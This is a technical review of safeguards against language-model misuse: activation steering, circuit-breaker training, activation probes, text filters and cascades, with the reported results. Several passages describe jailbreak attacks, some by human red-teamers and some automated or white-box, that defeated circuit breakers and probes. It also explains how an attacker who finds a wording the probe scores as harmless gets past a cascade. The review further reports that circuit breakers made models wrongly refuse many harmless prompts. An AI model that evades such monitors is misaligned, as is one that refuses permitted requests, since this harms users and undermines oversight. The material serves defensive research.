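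Ordinary steering carried over better to other languages. On a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away from it raised the rate to as much as 57.7%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the results by only about two percentage points, and at strong settings towards the assistant end the two worked about equally well. The direction therefore seems to depend less on language than the minimum does. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for all the translations and did not have people check them, which could have affected the results in less common languages.

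### Training a circuit breaker

Zou and colleagues had also shown in 2023 that a developer could train a model to produce the changed activations without being steered on every request. Many of the same researchers used this idea to make harmful answers incoherent in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). They argue that refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful answers, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still elicit one. Because many jailbreaks can lead to the same harmful answer, the researchers targeted the activations that go with the answer.

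The training uses two datasets. One contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safety training. A model that already refuses well might not process these answers as it would its own, so the researchers removed the request from some examples, leaving only the harmful answer. The other dataset contains text that the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also added examples of proper refusals, because without them the model lost some of its abilities.

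They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmful text, the training minimises the rerouting term:

*L*ₛ = ReLU(cos(original, new))

"Original" and "new" are the vectors that the two versions of the model compute for the same text at the same layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The cosine is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

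If the original vector is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The penalty is high because the vectors point in almost the same direction. If the new vector is (−4, 3), it is perpendicular to the original. The dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine and the penalty are both 0. ReLU keeps the penalty from falling below 0, so turning the new vector further would not reduce it.

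The later layers no longer receive the original pattern, which they had learned to turn into a harmful answer. The rerouting term does not specify what to write instead, and in practice the model often writes gibberish.

On the text that the model should handle as before, the training minimises the retention term:

*L*ᵣ = ‖original − new‖

The penalty is the distance between the two vectors. Moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) would give a penalty of 1.4, and moving to (−4, 3) would give 7.1. The ideal new vector for harmless text is therefore the original one.

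The full penalty is *c*ₛ*L*ₛ + *c*ᵣ*L*ᵣ, and the weights change over the *T* steps of training:

*c*ₛ = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*ᵣ = *αt*/2*T*

For Llama 3 8B, *α* was 10, so the weights start at about 10 for rerouting and 0 for retention, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through training, and end at 5 each. The training first disrupts harmful processing and then puts increasing emphasis on repairing any damage to the model's other processing.

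The researchers applied the rerouting term at layers 10 and 20. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which took 150 steps and 20 minutes on a single GPU. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could do the same for a model of this size. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the circuit breaker worked best on that category. Training on narrow categories, such as cybercrime, generalized less well to other categories than training on broad ones.

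### The results reported in 2024

The 2024 paper measured how often models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Cygnet, in the last row, is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations.

| Model | Complied, no attack | Complied, average of ten tests | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests |
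|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 57.8% | 76.7% | 7.60 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 16.5% | 31.7% | 6.00 | 61.2 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breaker | 4.9% | 9.8% | 7.53 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 12.4% | 38.1% | 8.05 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaker | 1.2% | 3.8% | 8.00 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.21 | 71.9 |

The ten tests are the plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers cut compliance by about 90% on average, with a loss of less than 1% on the capability tests, which was remarkable at the time. The researchers had not trained against the attacks.

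Circuit breakers also reduced compliance with harmful requests in a model that could use software tools. In a test of 100 such requests, compliance fell from 58% to 8%, and under an attack that forced the model to begin using a tool, it fell from 82% to 14%. The model's score on ordinary tool use rose slightly.

The clearest drawback was an increase in wrongful refusals. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, the circuit breaker raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, an increase of 4 percentage points. Anthropic's practical text filters in 2025 added 0.38 percentage points on the company's own traffic. The two figures come from different models and different requests, but the tenfold gap suggests that the circuit breaker was less precise.

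Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and set them to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breaker did. Across five tests on Llama 3 8B, average compliance was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with the circuit breaker. The attackers did not try to evade the probes, so these results may overstate how well the probes work. Still, the difference between the two safeguards was small compared with the improvement from adding either one.

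### Stronger attackers

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon retested the models independently, using an attack that requires access to their internals, and reached a 100% success rate. The original paper had reported rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for this type of attack. It had also called such an attacker unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to attackers who can only send text. The result does matter for open-weight models, where every attacker has access to the internals.

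In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B with a circuit breaker, using only a chat window. They hired experienced red-teamers. Up to three of them tried each request, with up to 30 minutes each. The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, while six automated attacks combined had succeeded on only 8.3%. Successful human attempts took 14 minutes on average.

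Cygnet did worse against people, failing on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% failure rate for every text-only attack. A developer who relied on the automated tests would have picked the version that was easier for people to break. The circuit breaker was still the strongest of the four defences in the study, and the weakest failed on 87.9% of requests.

Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. The human results therefore do not contradict the paper's figures, but they show that little can be inferred from those figures about ordinary chat services, where users can keep talking.

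Automated attacks have since become effective against circuit breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that one trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. The paper argues that tests with a fixed set of attacks cannot show that a defence is robust, because real attackers adapt to it. A hosted service can make adaptation harder by limiting attempts and banning accounts that keep trying, but a circuit breaker does neither by itself.

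### Wrongful refusals and a newer variant

The red-teamers who attacked these models also complained that the models handled harmless requests badly. One reported that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease. Another found that Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained circuit breakers on three small models, adding harmful multi-turn conversations to the training data. They then tested the models on harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects, such as a question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine. With a circuit breaker, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused far more of these prompts than the original model did.

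The researchers found that the circuit breaker had not cleanly separated harmful text from this borderline harmless text, so disrupting one also disrupted the other. Their variant adds a third term to the training:

ReLU(cos(new refusal, original borderline))

The first vector is the new model's representation of a refusal, and the second is the original model's representation of a borderline harmless exchange. After training, the new model represents most harmful text like a refusal, so making these two vectors perpendicular moves its representations of harmful text away from those of borderline text. The retention term keeps the representations of borderline text close to the original ones.

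| Llama 3 8B | Success of the strongest multi-turn attack tested | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Harmless prompts refused, PHTest | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% | 79.1 |
| Circuit breaker | 16.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 78.5 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 78.7 |

The variant kept the protection and removed most of the extra refusals, although it still refused twice as many PHTest prompts as the original. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. These tests use prompts chosen to look suspicious, so refusal rates on everyday traffic would be much lower. The attack figures come from automated attacks, and human attackers had been far more successful than automated ones against the earlier circuit breakers.

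Conventional capability benchmarks show almost none of this. The model with the ordinary circuit breaker scored less than one point lower in mathematics but refused more than half of the harmless PHTest prompts. Anyone considering a circuit breaker should ask for its refusal rate on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, as well as its benchmark scores.

### Use in released products

Gray Swan AI, the company where much of the 2024 work took place, released a product with circuit breakers called Cygnet, available through a chat site and an API. The chat site ended a conversation when the circuit breaker detected harmful content, but the API let the user continue. Being able to continue raised the red-teamers' success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%, so a host that uses a circuit breaker has to decide what happens after it triggers.

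Steering has also reached customers through Goodfire's Ember, though as a general tool for controlling an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of the text filters and probes that guard their largest models. None of the three is known to have announced using steering or circuit breakers against misuse in a released model, but they may use these techniques without announcing it.

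A classifier has practical advantages over a circuit breaker. A service can quickly adjust a probe's threshold, apply the probe only to certain subjects, or relax it for a vetted biology laboratory. A circuit breaker is part of the weights, so loosening it for one customer requires running a second version of the model. It also leaves no record of attempted misuse unless the host adds a monitor. The 2024 paper suggests adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has triggered, so the service can stop the gibberish output and show the user a clear message.

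Steering is easier to switch on and off for individual requests, but the host needs serving software that can change activations, and each new model needs its own directions and minimums. Capping might take little extra work for a company that already runs probes, since it could use the probes' scores to choose which conversations to cap.

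## Testing probes against text filters

A host that can read a model's activations can use a probe, a text filter or both. To choose, it needs to know which catches more misuse at the same false-alarm rate and what each costs to run. The most striking result in favour of probes comes from Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison of its cyber-misuse probe with three large language models. Other comparisons, some with better-matched competitors, have been less favourable to probes.

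### What a fair comparison requires

For a fair comparison, the probe and the text filter need the same false-alarm rate, because either can catch more misuse if its threshold is lowered. Researchers also have to decide whether to count false alarms per message or per conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Another classifier with the same rate per message might make most of its errors in a few conversations, and so flag far fewer conversations overall.

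A fair comparison requires giving the probe and the text filter the same policy and equal training. Many cyber requests are borderline, such as a request to scan a network for weaknesses when the user doesn't say who owns it. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples learns how the labeller decides such cases, while one given only written instructions lacks that information. If the trained classifier performs better, the examples may be the reason, whether it reads the model's activations or text.

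The harmless traffic in the test should resemble what the service receives, including long sessions and legitimate security work, because false-alarm rates vary widely between datasets.

Finally, the comparison should count hardware as well as arithmetic. Researchers often count only arithmetic operations because they can estimate the number from a classifier's size. But a host pays for GPUs, and a probe that does little arithmetic can still slow a model down if users have to wait for its scores.

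### Reflection AI's test on agent conversations

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe has about 350,000 weights. It reads each token's 5,120 activations at one layer, reduces them to 64 numbers and uses those to update a running summary of the conversation. Each score can therefore reflect earlier messages, and the computation per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer.

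The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations in which an AI agent used software tools to carry out tasks. About half came from deployment, a third from an automated red-teaming system, and the rest from outside vendors. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then worked through a series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy to label each chunk harmful or harmless, and left the chunk unlabelled if it could not reach a clear answer. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful.

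For comparison, the researchers prompted three general-purpose models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to act as text filters. Each filter received the policy and the conversation up to the end of a chunk, then scored that chunk from 0 to 100. In one test conversation, a user asked the agent to check some machines and then to destroy a billing database. The probe flagged the second request, but Kimi K3 scored it 55, just below its threshold of 63, and did not flag it.

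The researchers set each classifier's thresholds on validation data, aiming to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations. They then tested all the classifiers on 6,282 other conversations.

| Classifier | Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
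| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.8% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.9% | 52.0% | 40.1% | 85.8% |

At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The gap nearly closes when measured by conversation, to 94.1% against 92.6%, because flagging any one chunk of a harmful conversation counts as catching it. The probe's lead is larger at the 1% setting, where its closest competitor is GLM-5.3 Flash, which did better than Kimi K3 despite using only about a sixth as many weights per token.

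One flag per conversation is enough for reviewing accounts after the fact, but stopping a dangerous command requires flagging the right chunk in time. The probe does worse by that standard than its 94.1% suggests, because in 34% of the harmful conversations it had raised no flag by the end of the first harmful chunk.

The chunk figures at the 5% setting also favour the probe somewhat, because the researchers matched false alarms by conversation rather than by chunk. The probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. Some of these flags may have been correct. The probe flagged 21% of harmless chunks in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. Many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read did seem to contain harmful content.

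The comparison is cleaner at the 1% setting, where the probe and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged almost the same share of harmless chunks (1.59% and 1.57%). The probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and GLM-5.3 Flash caught 36.8%, so the probe was clearly better at locating the harm in these conversations.

The probe's running summary helped with this. A simpler probe that scored each token separately caught 83.3% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, ten percentage points less than the full design, but it caught almost as many harmful conversations (92.7%).

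### Isolated requests and ordinary coding

The probe was trained on long agent conversations, so the researchers also tested it on single requests from CyberSecEval, a set of tests published by Meta. They kept the thresholds from the earlier test. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful requests and the best text filter caught 62.2%. But the probe also flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while GLM-5.3 Flash flagged two and the other two filters flagged one each. Over the range of false-alarm rates up to 10%, all three filters did slightly better than the probe. A chat service that mostly receives single questions therefore has little reason to expect the probe to beat text filters as it did on agent conversations.

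The text filters also raised fewer false alarms on harmless coding work. On 3,217 real coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 at the 5% setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged three, Kimi K3 flagged one and GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none. At those rates, 100,000 harmless sessions would produce about 560 false alarms from the probe and about 31 from Kimi K3. Kimi K3's rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flagged session, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.18%, is less than a third of the probe's rate.

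The probe had many more chances to raise a false alarm, though, because it scored every token, and the longest session had about a million. The filters usually scored each whole session once, with thresholds set for whole sessions. Scoring a session after it ends would be too late to stop misuse during it. The sessions also contained no misuse, so they can't show how much the filters would catch when scoring whole sessions.

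The source of the test data also made a large difference. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated red-teaming system but only 72.7% of those from deployment. A host should expect a rate closer to 72.7% on its own traffic, or lower if that traffic is unlike anything in the training data.

### What the probe costs to run

Reflection AI estimates that the probe needs about 688,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam needs roughly 46 billion, so the probe adds about 0.0015% to Beam's computation. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token it reads, about 300,000 times as many as the probe.

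A text filter that checks every chunk also has to be called repeatedly. The average test conversation had about 19 scored chunks, and the filter would receive the conversation so far for each one. The researchers assumed that a cache would save 85% of the work by avoiding most of the re-reading.

On real hardware, the probe's overhead was far larger than 0.0015%. The researchers ran Beam on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users and held back each token until the probe had scored it:

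| Set-up | Output lost | Typical wait for a complete response |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 3.16 seconds |
| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 seconds |
| Probe has a fifth GPU | 0.6% | 3.50 seconds |

The 4.8% loss is about 3,000 times the loss estimated from arithmetic alone. That estimate leaves out the time spent scheduling the probe and moving activations.

Adding a fifth GPU for the probe nearly eliminates the loss of output but requires 25% more hardware. Output per GPU falls by about 20%, so sharing GPUs is much cheaper for a host that can accept slightly slower responses. The study tested one extra GPU for each copy of the model. A large service might be able to use one probe GPU for several copies, which would improve these figures.

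The researchers did not measure the text filters on a live service, so the study gives no hardware cost for them. A filter as large as Kimi K3 would cost far more to run than the probe because it needs many GPUs of its own. A host could instead use a small guard model like GLiGuard, which would be much cheaper, but the study did not include any models of this kind.

### Whether access to activations explains the lead

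The probe did better than the text filters, but it differed from them in two ways, either of which could explain the result. It read Beam's activations, while the filters read text. It had also been trained on a million chunks labelled under the policy in the test, while the filters had only a prompt and no training on the policy.

Training alone can make a large difference. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, trained text classifiers beat prompted filters built on a larger model, even though both read only text. The researchers ran all three of Reflection AI's filters with little reasoning, so those filters may also have had some room to improve without training.

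The labels also favoured the probe. The same process labelled the training and test data, so the probe had a million examples of how that process applied the policy, including its mistakes. The filters had a prompt with 42 detailed rules and one attempt at each chunk, while the labelling process could make many calls and explore both answers to a difficult question. A filter could apply a rule reasonably and still be marked wrong because the labelling process had applied it differently.

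The test was easier for the filters in one respect, because they received completed chunks with the boundaries already marked, while the probe had to score tokens as they arrived.

Another experiment in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* helps separate the effect of access to a model's internals from the effect of training. The researchers trained two versions of the same kind of probe on the same activations. One version had a label for each chunk, and the other had a single label for each conversation. The performance measure summarises recall at false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

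| Classifier | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful actions and answers | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on chunk labels | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| Probe trained on conversation labels | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 0.849 | 0.754 | 0.910 |

The probe trained only on conversation labels was much worse than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful parts of a conversation. Access to activations alone therefore can't explain why the probe trained on detailed labels beat Kimi K3 at that task. Both probes also beat Kimi K3 at classifying whole conversations, but both had been trained on tens of thousands of labelled conversations.

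The source of the training data mattered almost as much. A probe trained only on conversations from the red-teaming system scored 0.698 on chunks from deployment and the vendors. One trained on a similar amount of mixed data scored 0.836, a gain of 0.138. The full probe's lead over Kimi K3 on all test chunks was smaller, at 0.103. The two differences are only roughly comparable because they come from different test data and slightly different scoring, but training could plausibly account for the whole lead.

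The next step would be to fine-tune a text filter on the same million chunks and compare it with the probe at the same false-alarm rate. If the filter matched the probe, the probe would still need far less computation, but a customer with only an API could get similar detection by paying for a filter. If the filter caught far fewer harmful chunks, that would be much stronger evidence that the activations contain information a separate model does not get from the text.

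Outsiders with enough hardware could do part of this work by training a new probe on Beam. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection AI released the model's weights on October 16, 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch adds that the weights are on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. To check the 93.1%, outsiders would need the original probe and the labelled test conversations. Reflection AI's paper does not announce a download of the trained probe.

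### Comparisons with trained text filters

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* makes a more equal comparison. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, a category that is broader than misuse and includes requests for medical or financial advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned four smaller language models on the same set of about 8,000 synthetic examples. They also prompted six models, including Llama 3.3 70B itself, to do the task without fine-tuning.

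The test used six datasets that differed substantially from the training examples. On average, the main probe gave a randomly chosen high-stakes text a higher score than a low-stakes one 91.6% of the time. It beat the smallest text monitors, which had about a billion weights, and a fine-tuned Gemma model with 12 billion. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights and the largest prompted models did better than the probe.

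At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that neither would be good enough to block requests on its own. But the text monitor did better than the probe, the opposite of Reflection AI's result. In Google's work on Gemini, a language model also made fewer errors than the probe.

The probe's advantage was that it needed about a million times fewer arithmetic operations than a text monitor with 8 billion weights, because Llama 3.3 70B had already computed the activations. This is much more than the tenfold to 500-fold saving that Goodfire reported with Rakuten, where a second model had to run to produce the activations. However, McKenzie and colleagues counted only arithmetic, and Reflection AI's measurements show that this can leave out a lot.

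Their results also show that a comparison depends strongly on the effort put into the methods a probe is tested against. They tried four prompts on each model and found that the choice of prompt could greatly change how well the smaller models performed. The fine-tuned Gemma model did worse on new datasets than the smaller Llama model, possibly because the researchers had not found the best training settings. A study that used one careless prompt or one badly trained filter could easily make a probe look better than it is.

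As few as 32 examples from the datasets used in the test improved the probe significantly, and with more it outperformed every prompted monitor. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so they couldn't tell whether those monitors would have improved as much. Still, a host that labels a few dozen of its own conversations can probably make a probe noticeably better.

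Without such examples, the ranking varied by subject. On a collection of prompts written to elicit harmful answers, the probe beat every text monitor except Llama 3.3 70B. On posts about mental health, almost every text monitor beat the probe, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Single words could also mislead the probe, which rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

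Tillman and Mossing found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting, which seems to conflict with these results. McKenzie and colleagues suggest two reasons why those probes did better. Tillman and Mossing trained them on real data that was more like the test data, and they may have put less work into the prompts.

Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* gives better evidence for using a model's internals. Anthropic generated the training data for its classifiers in the same way as for its text filters, which removes much of the advantage that Reflection AI's probe had. The best method fine-tuned a small part of the main model to act as a classifier and reused the activations from the rest. It added about as much computation as one extra layer and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the cost of running the model.

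This method is more elaborate than a simple probe, but it needs the same access. The comparison suggests that a host with access to the internals can match a good text filter's detection using a small fraction of the computation, but it doesn't show a large gain in detection.

An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and in performance at low false-alarm rates and on new kinds of data. The probes and text classifiers also made unrelated errors, so one could catch some of what the other missed even when their overall scores were similar.

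These studies give strong evidence that probes are cheap, but much weaker evidence that they detect more than text filters. Reflection AI's result is the exception, but it is also the only one in which the probe was trained and the filter was not. A company with access to activations can reasonably start with a probe because it is cheap. A company without that access can get comparable detection in many cases if it can afford a capable filter and has suitable data to train it.

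### Attackers who adapt

All these figures may fall once attackers know about the classifier. An automated agent from Gray Swan made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. When Reflection AI replayed the successful attacks with the probe, the probe did not flag 87 of them, or 0.56% of all the attacks, covering 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay can't show how the probe would perform against an agent trying to evade it.

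*Activation Monitoring* found probes more robust than text classifiers under attack, at every level of attacker access. But McKenzie and colleagues warn against using a single probe for critical decisions, citing research in which targeted attacks evaded probes. Such attacks often require access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted model don't have. Feedback can help attackers even without that access, as it did when Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks. A host should test a probe against attackers who can see what it blocks before using it to block requests.

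## Combining probes and text filters in one system

A probe that is not reliable enough to block requests can still help select requests for closer review. A host can run the probe, which uses little compute, on all traffic and call a compute-intensive text filter only when the probe's score is inconclusive. Anthropic and Google have both tested this arrangement, called a cascade, on their own models.

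### Two thresholds

In a cascade, the service sets two thresholds for the probe's score, for example 0.2 and 0.95. It passes exchanges that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the text filter, which decides whether to flag them.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. At the lower threshold, the probe has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. To keep the example simple, there is no upper threshold, so the filter reads everything the probe escalates:

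95 + 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,090 exchanges

If the filter has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate on these exchanges, it catches about 86 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful exchanges caught, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | Exchanges the filter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Filter alone | 90 | 19,998 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 86 | 1,000 | 50,090 |

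The filter runs on only 5% of traffic. If running it on all traffic would add 25% to the cost of the main model, running it on 5% adds about 1.25%, plus the small cost of the probe. Most users also don't have to wait for the filter.

The probe and the filter must now both flag an exchange before the service acts on it, so their rates multiply. The cascade's false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, and its recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. A host could also get 1,000 false alarms with the filter alone by raising its threshold, but the filter would then catch fewer than 90 harmful exchanges and would still have to process all one million exchanges.

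A false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable for the probe because its false alarms use extra computing time but don't directly lead to refusals. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to passing a request to a manager instead of turning it down.

The upper threshold saves the filter very little work when misuse is rare. If 40 of the harmful exchanges and 20 harmless ones scored high enough for the probe to flag them by itself, the filter would have 60 fewer exchanges to check out of 50,090. The main benefit is that the filter can't clear an exchange that the probe scores above the threshold.

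### Errors that both classifiers make

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the filter wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless exchanges it receives. A host would normally measure that rate on ordinary traffic, but the filter in a cascade receives only exchanges that the probe has already flagged. Both classifiers could easily flag a pharmacology student's question about nerve toxins by mistake.

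On its own, the filter would wrongly flag about 20,000 of the million exchanges. If the probe escalates 5% of those, the same rate as for other harmless exchanges, the result is the 1,000 false alarms in the example. If it escalates half of them, there are 10,000. If it escalates them all, there are 20,000, and the cascade saves computation but prevents none of the filter's false alarms.

Shared misses have the opposite effect, raising the number of harmful exchanges the cascade catches. The probe misses five harmful exchanges and the filter alone would miss ten. If the filter's ten include the probe's five, the cascade misses only those ten and catches 90, slightly more than in the example.

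But the probe's recall can fall when users try to evade the system. Someone who finds a wording that the probe scores as harmless can keep using it. The cascade will never pass those requests to the filter, so even a very good filter won't catch them.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on prompts about biological weapons. A classifier that needed less compute selected which prompts to send to the largest model in the study. When this first classifier was a moving-average probe or a single retrained layer, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest model on every prompt, with no significant loss in performance.

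Some of these cascades did slightly better than the largest model alone. The researchers attribute this to the two classifiers making different errors, so that the one that used less compute removed many of the other's false alarms and few of its correct flags. In the worked example, adding the probe likewise removes 19,000 of the filter's false alarms and about four of its correct flags. The researchers' tests used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody had tried to fool these particular classifiers.

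### Reading the response in its conversation

Anthropic's next system had to withstand deliberate attacks. The company's 2025 text filters used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the response. Further testing revealed attacks in which the prompt and the response each looked harmless on its own.

The sentence "Heat it gently for an hour, then strain it" could come from a recipe for stock or from instructions for making something dangerous. A classifier that sees only the response can't distinguish the two, so it will either flag harmless recipes or miss dangerous instructions.

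These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get worse answers, but the gap between the two lower scores suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response alongside the prompt in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well on whole exchanges. This model was larger than the old response classifier, so the change increased the compute used by the safeguards by 50%.

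The researchers paid red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate.

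Finding only two vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break, though. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and chance would give two or fewer about one time in five. The time that successful attacks took also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

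### From two text filters to a probe and a filter

To reduce compute, Anthropic first built a cascade from text filters alone. A small exchange classifier checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a classifier about three times as large, made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange, so making the large one more efficient would have saved little. A probe could do the small classifier's job with almost no added compute.

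The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using about a quarter of the examples they had used for the text classifiers. They tested the probe, a small text classifier and a large one on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, with each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small text classifier and almost as few as the large one. It also flagged more harmless science questions.

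This comparison is better matched than Reflection AI's because the probe and the text classifiers learned the same policy from the same pool of examples. Its result agrees with the other well-matched comparisons.

The probe was more useful in combination. The large text classifier's scores on attacks agreed less closely with the probe's scores than with the small text classifier's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while averaging those of the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the large classifier.

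The final system therefore doesn't let the filter overrule the probe. The probe watches each exchange as the model writes, and when its score passes a threshold, the service calls the filter and combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(filter)

Suppose a service computes *z* by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the filter's score, and refuses when *z* is above 2. Both are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so they can be negative. An exchange that scores 5 on the probe and −1 on the filter gets 2.75 − 0.45 = 2.3, so the service refuses it, even though it would have passed on the filter's score alone. An exchange that scores 3 on the probe and 0 on the filter gets 1.65 and passes, although the probe's score alone would have led to a refusal.

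### Cost, refusals and red-teaming results

The paper compares four systems, with the older design's cost set at 100%.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text filters | 27.8% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
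| Probe, then probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction also comes from a newer model and more efficient software rather than from the cascades. Those two changes cut the large classifier's compute to about a third before the researchers added anything in front of it.

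Hosts care about how much a safeguard adds to the cost of running the main model. Anthropic puts the added cost of the combined system at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the original classifiers. At that price, a company could afford similar safeguards for several kinds of misuse, though each would still need its own policy, training data and red-teaming.

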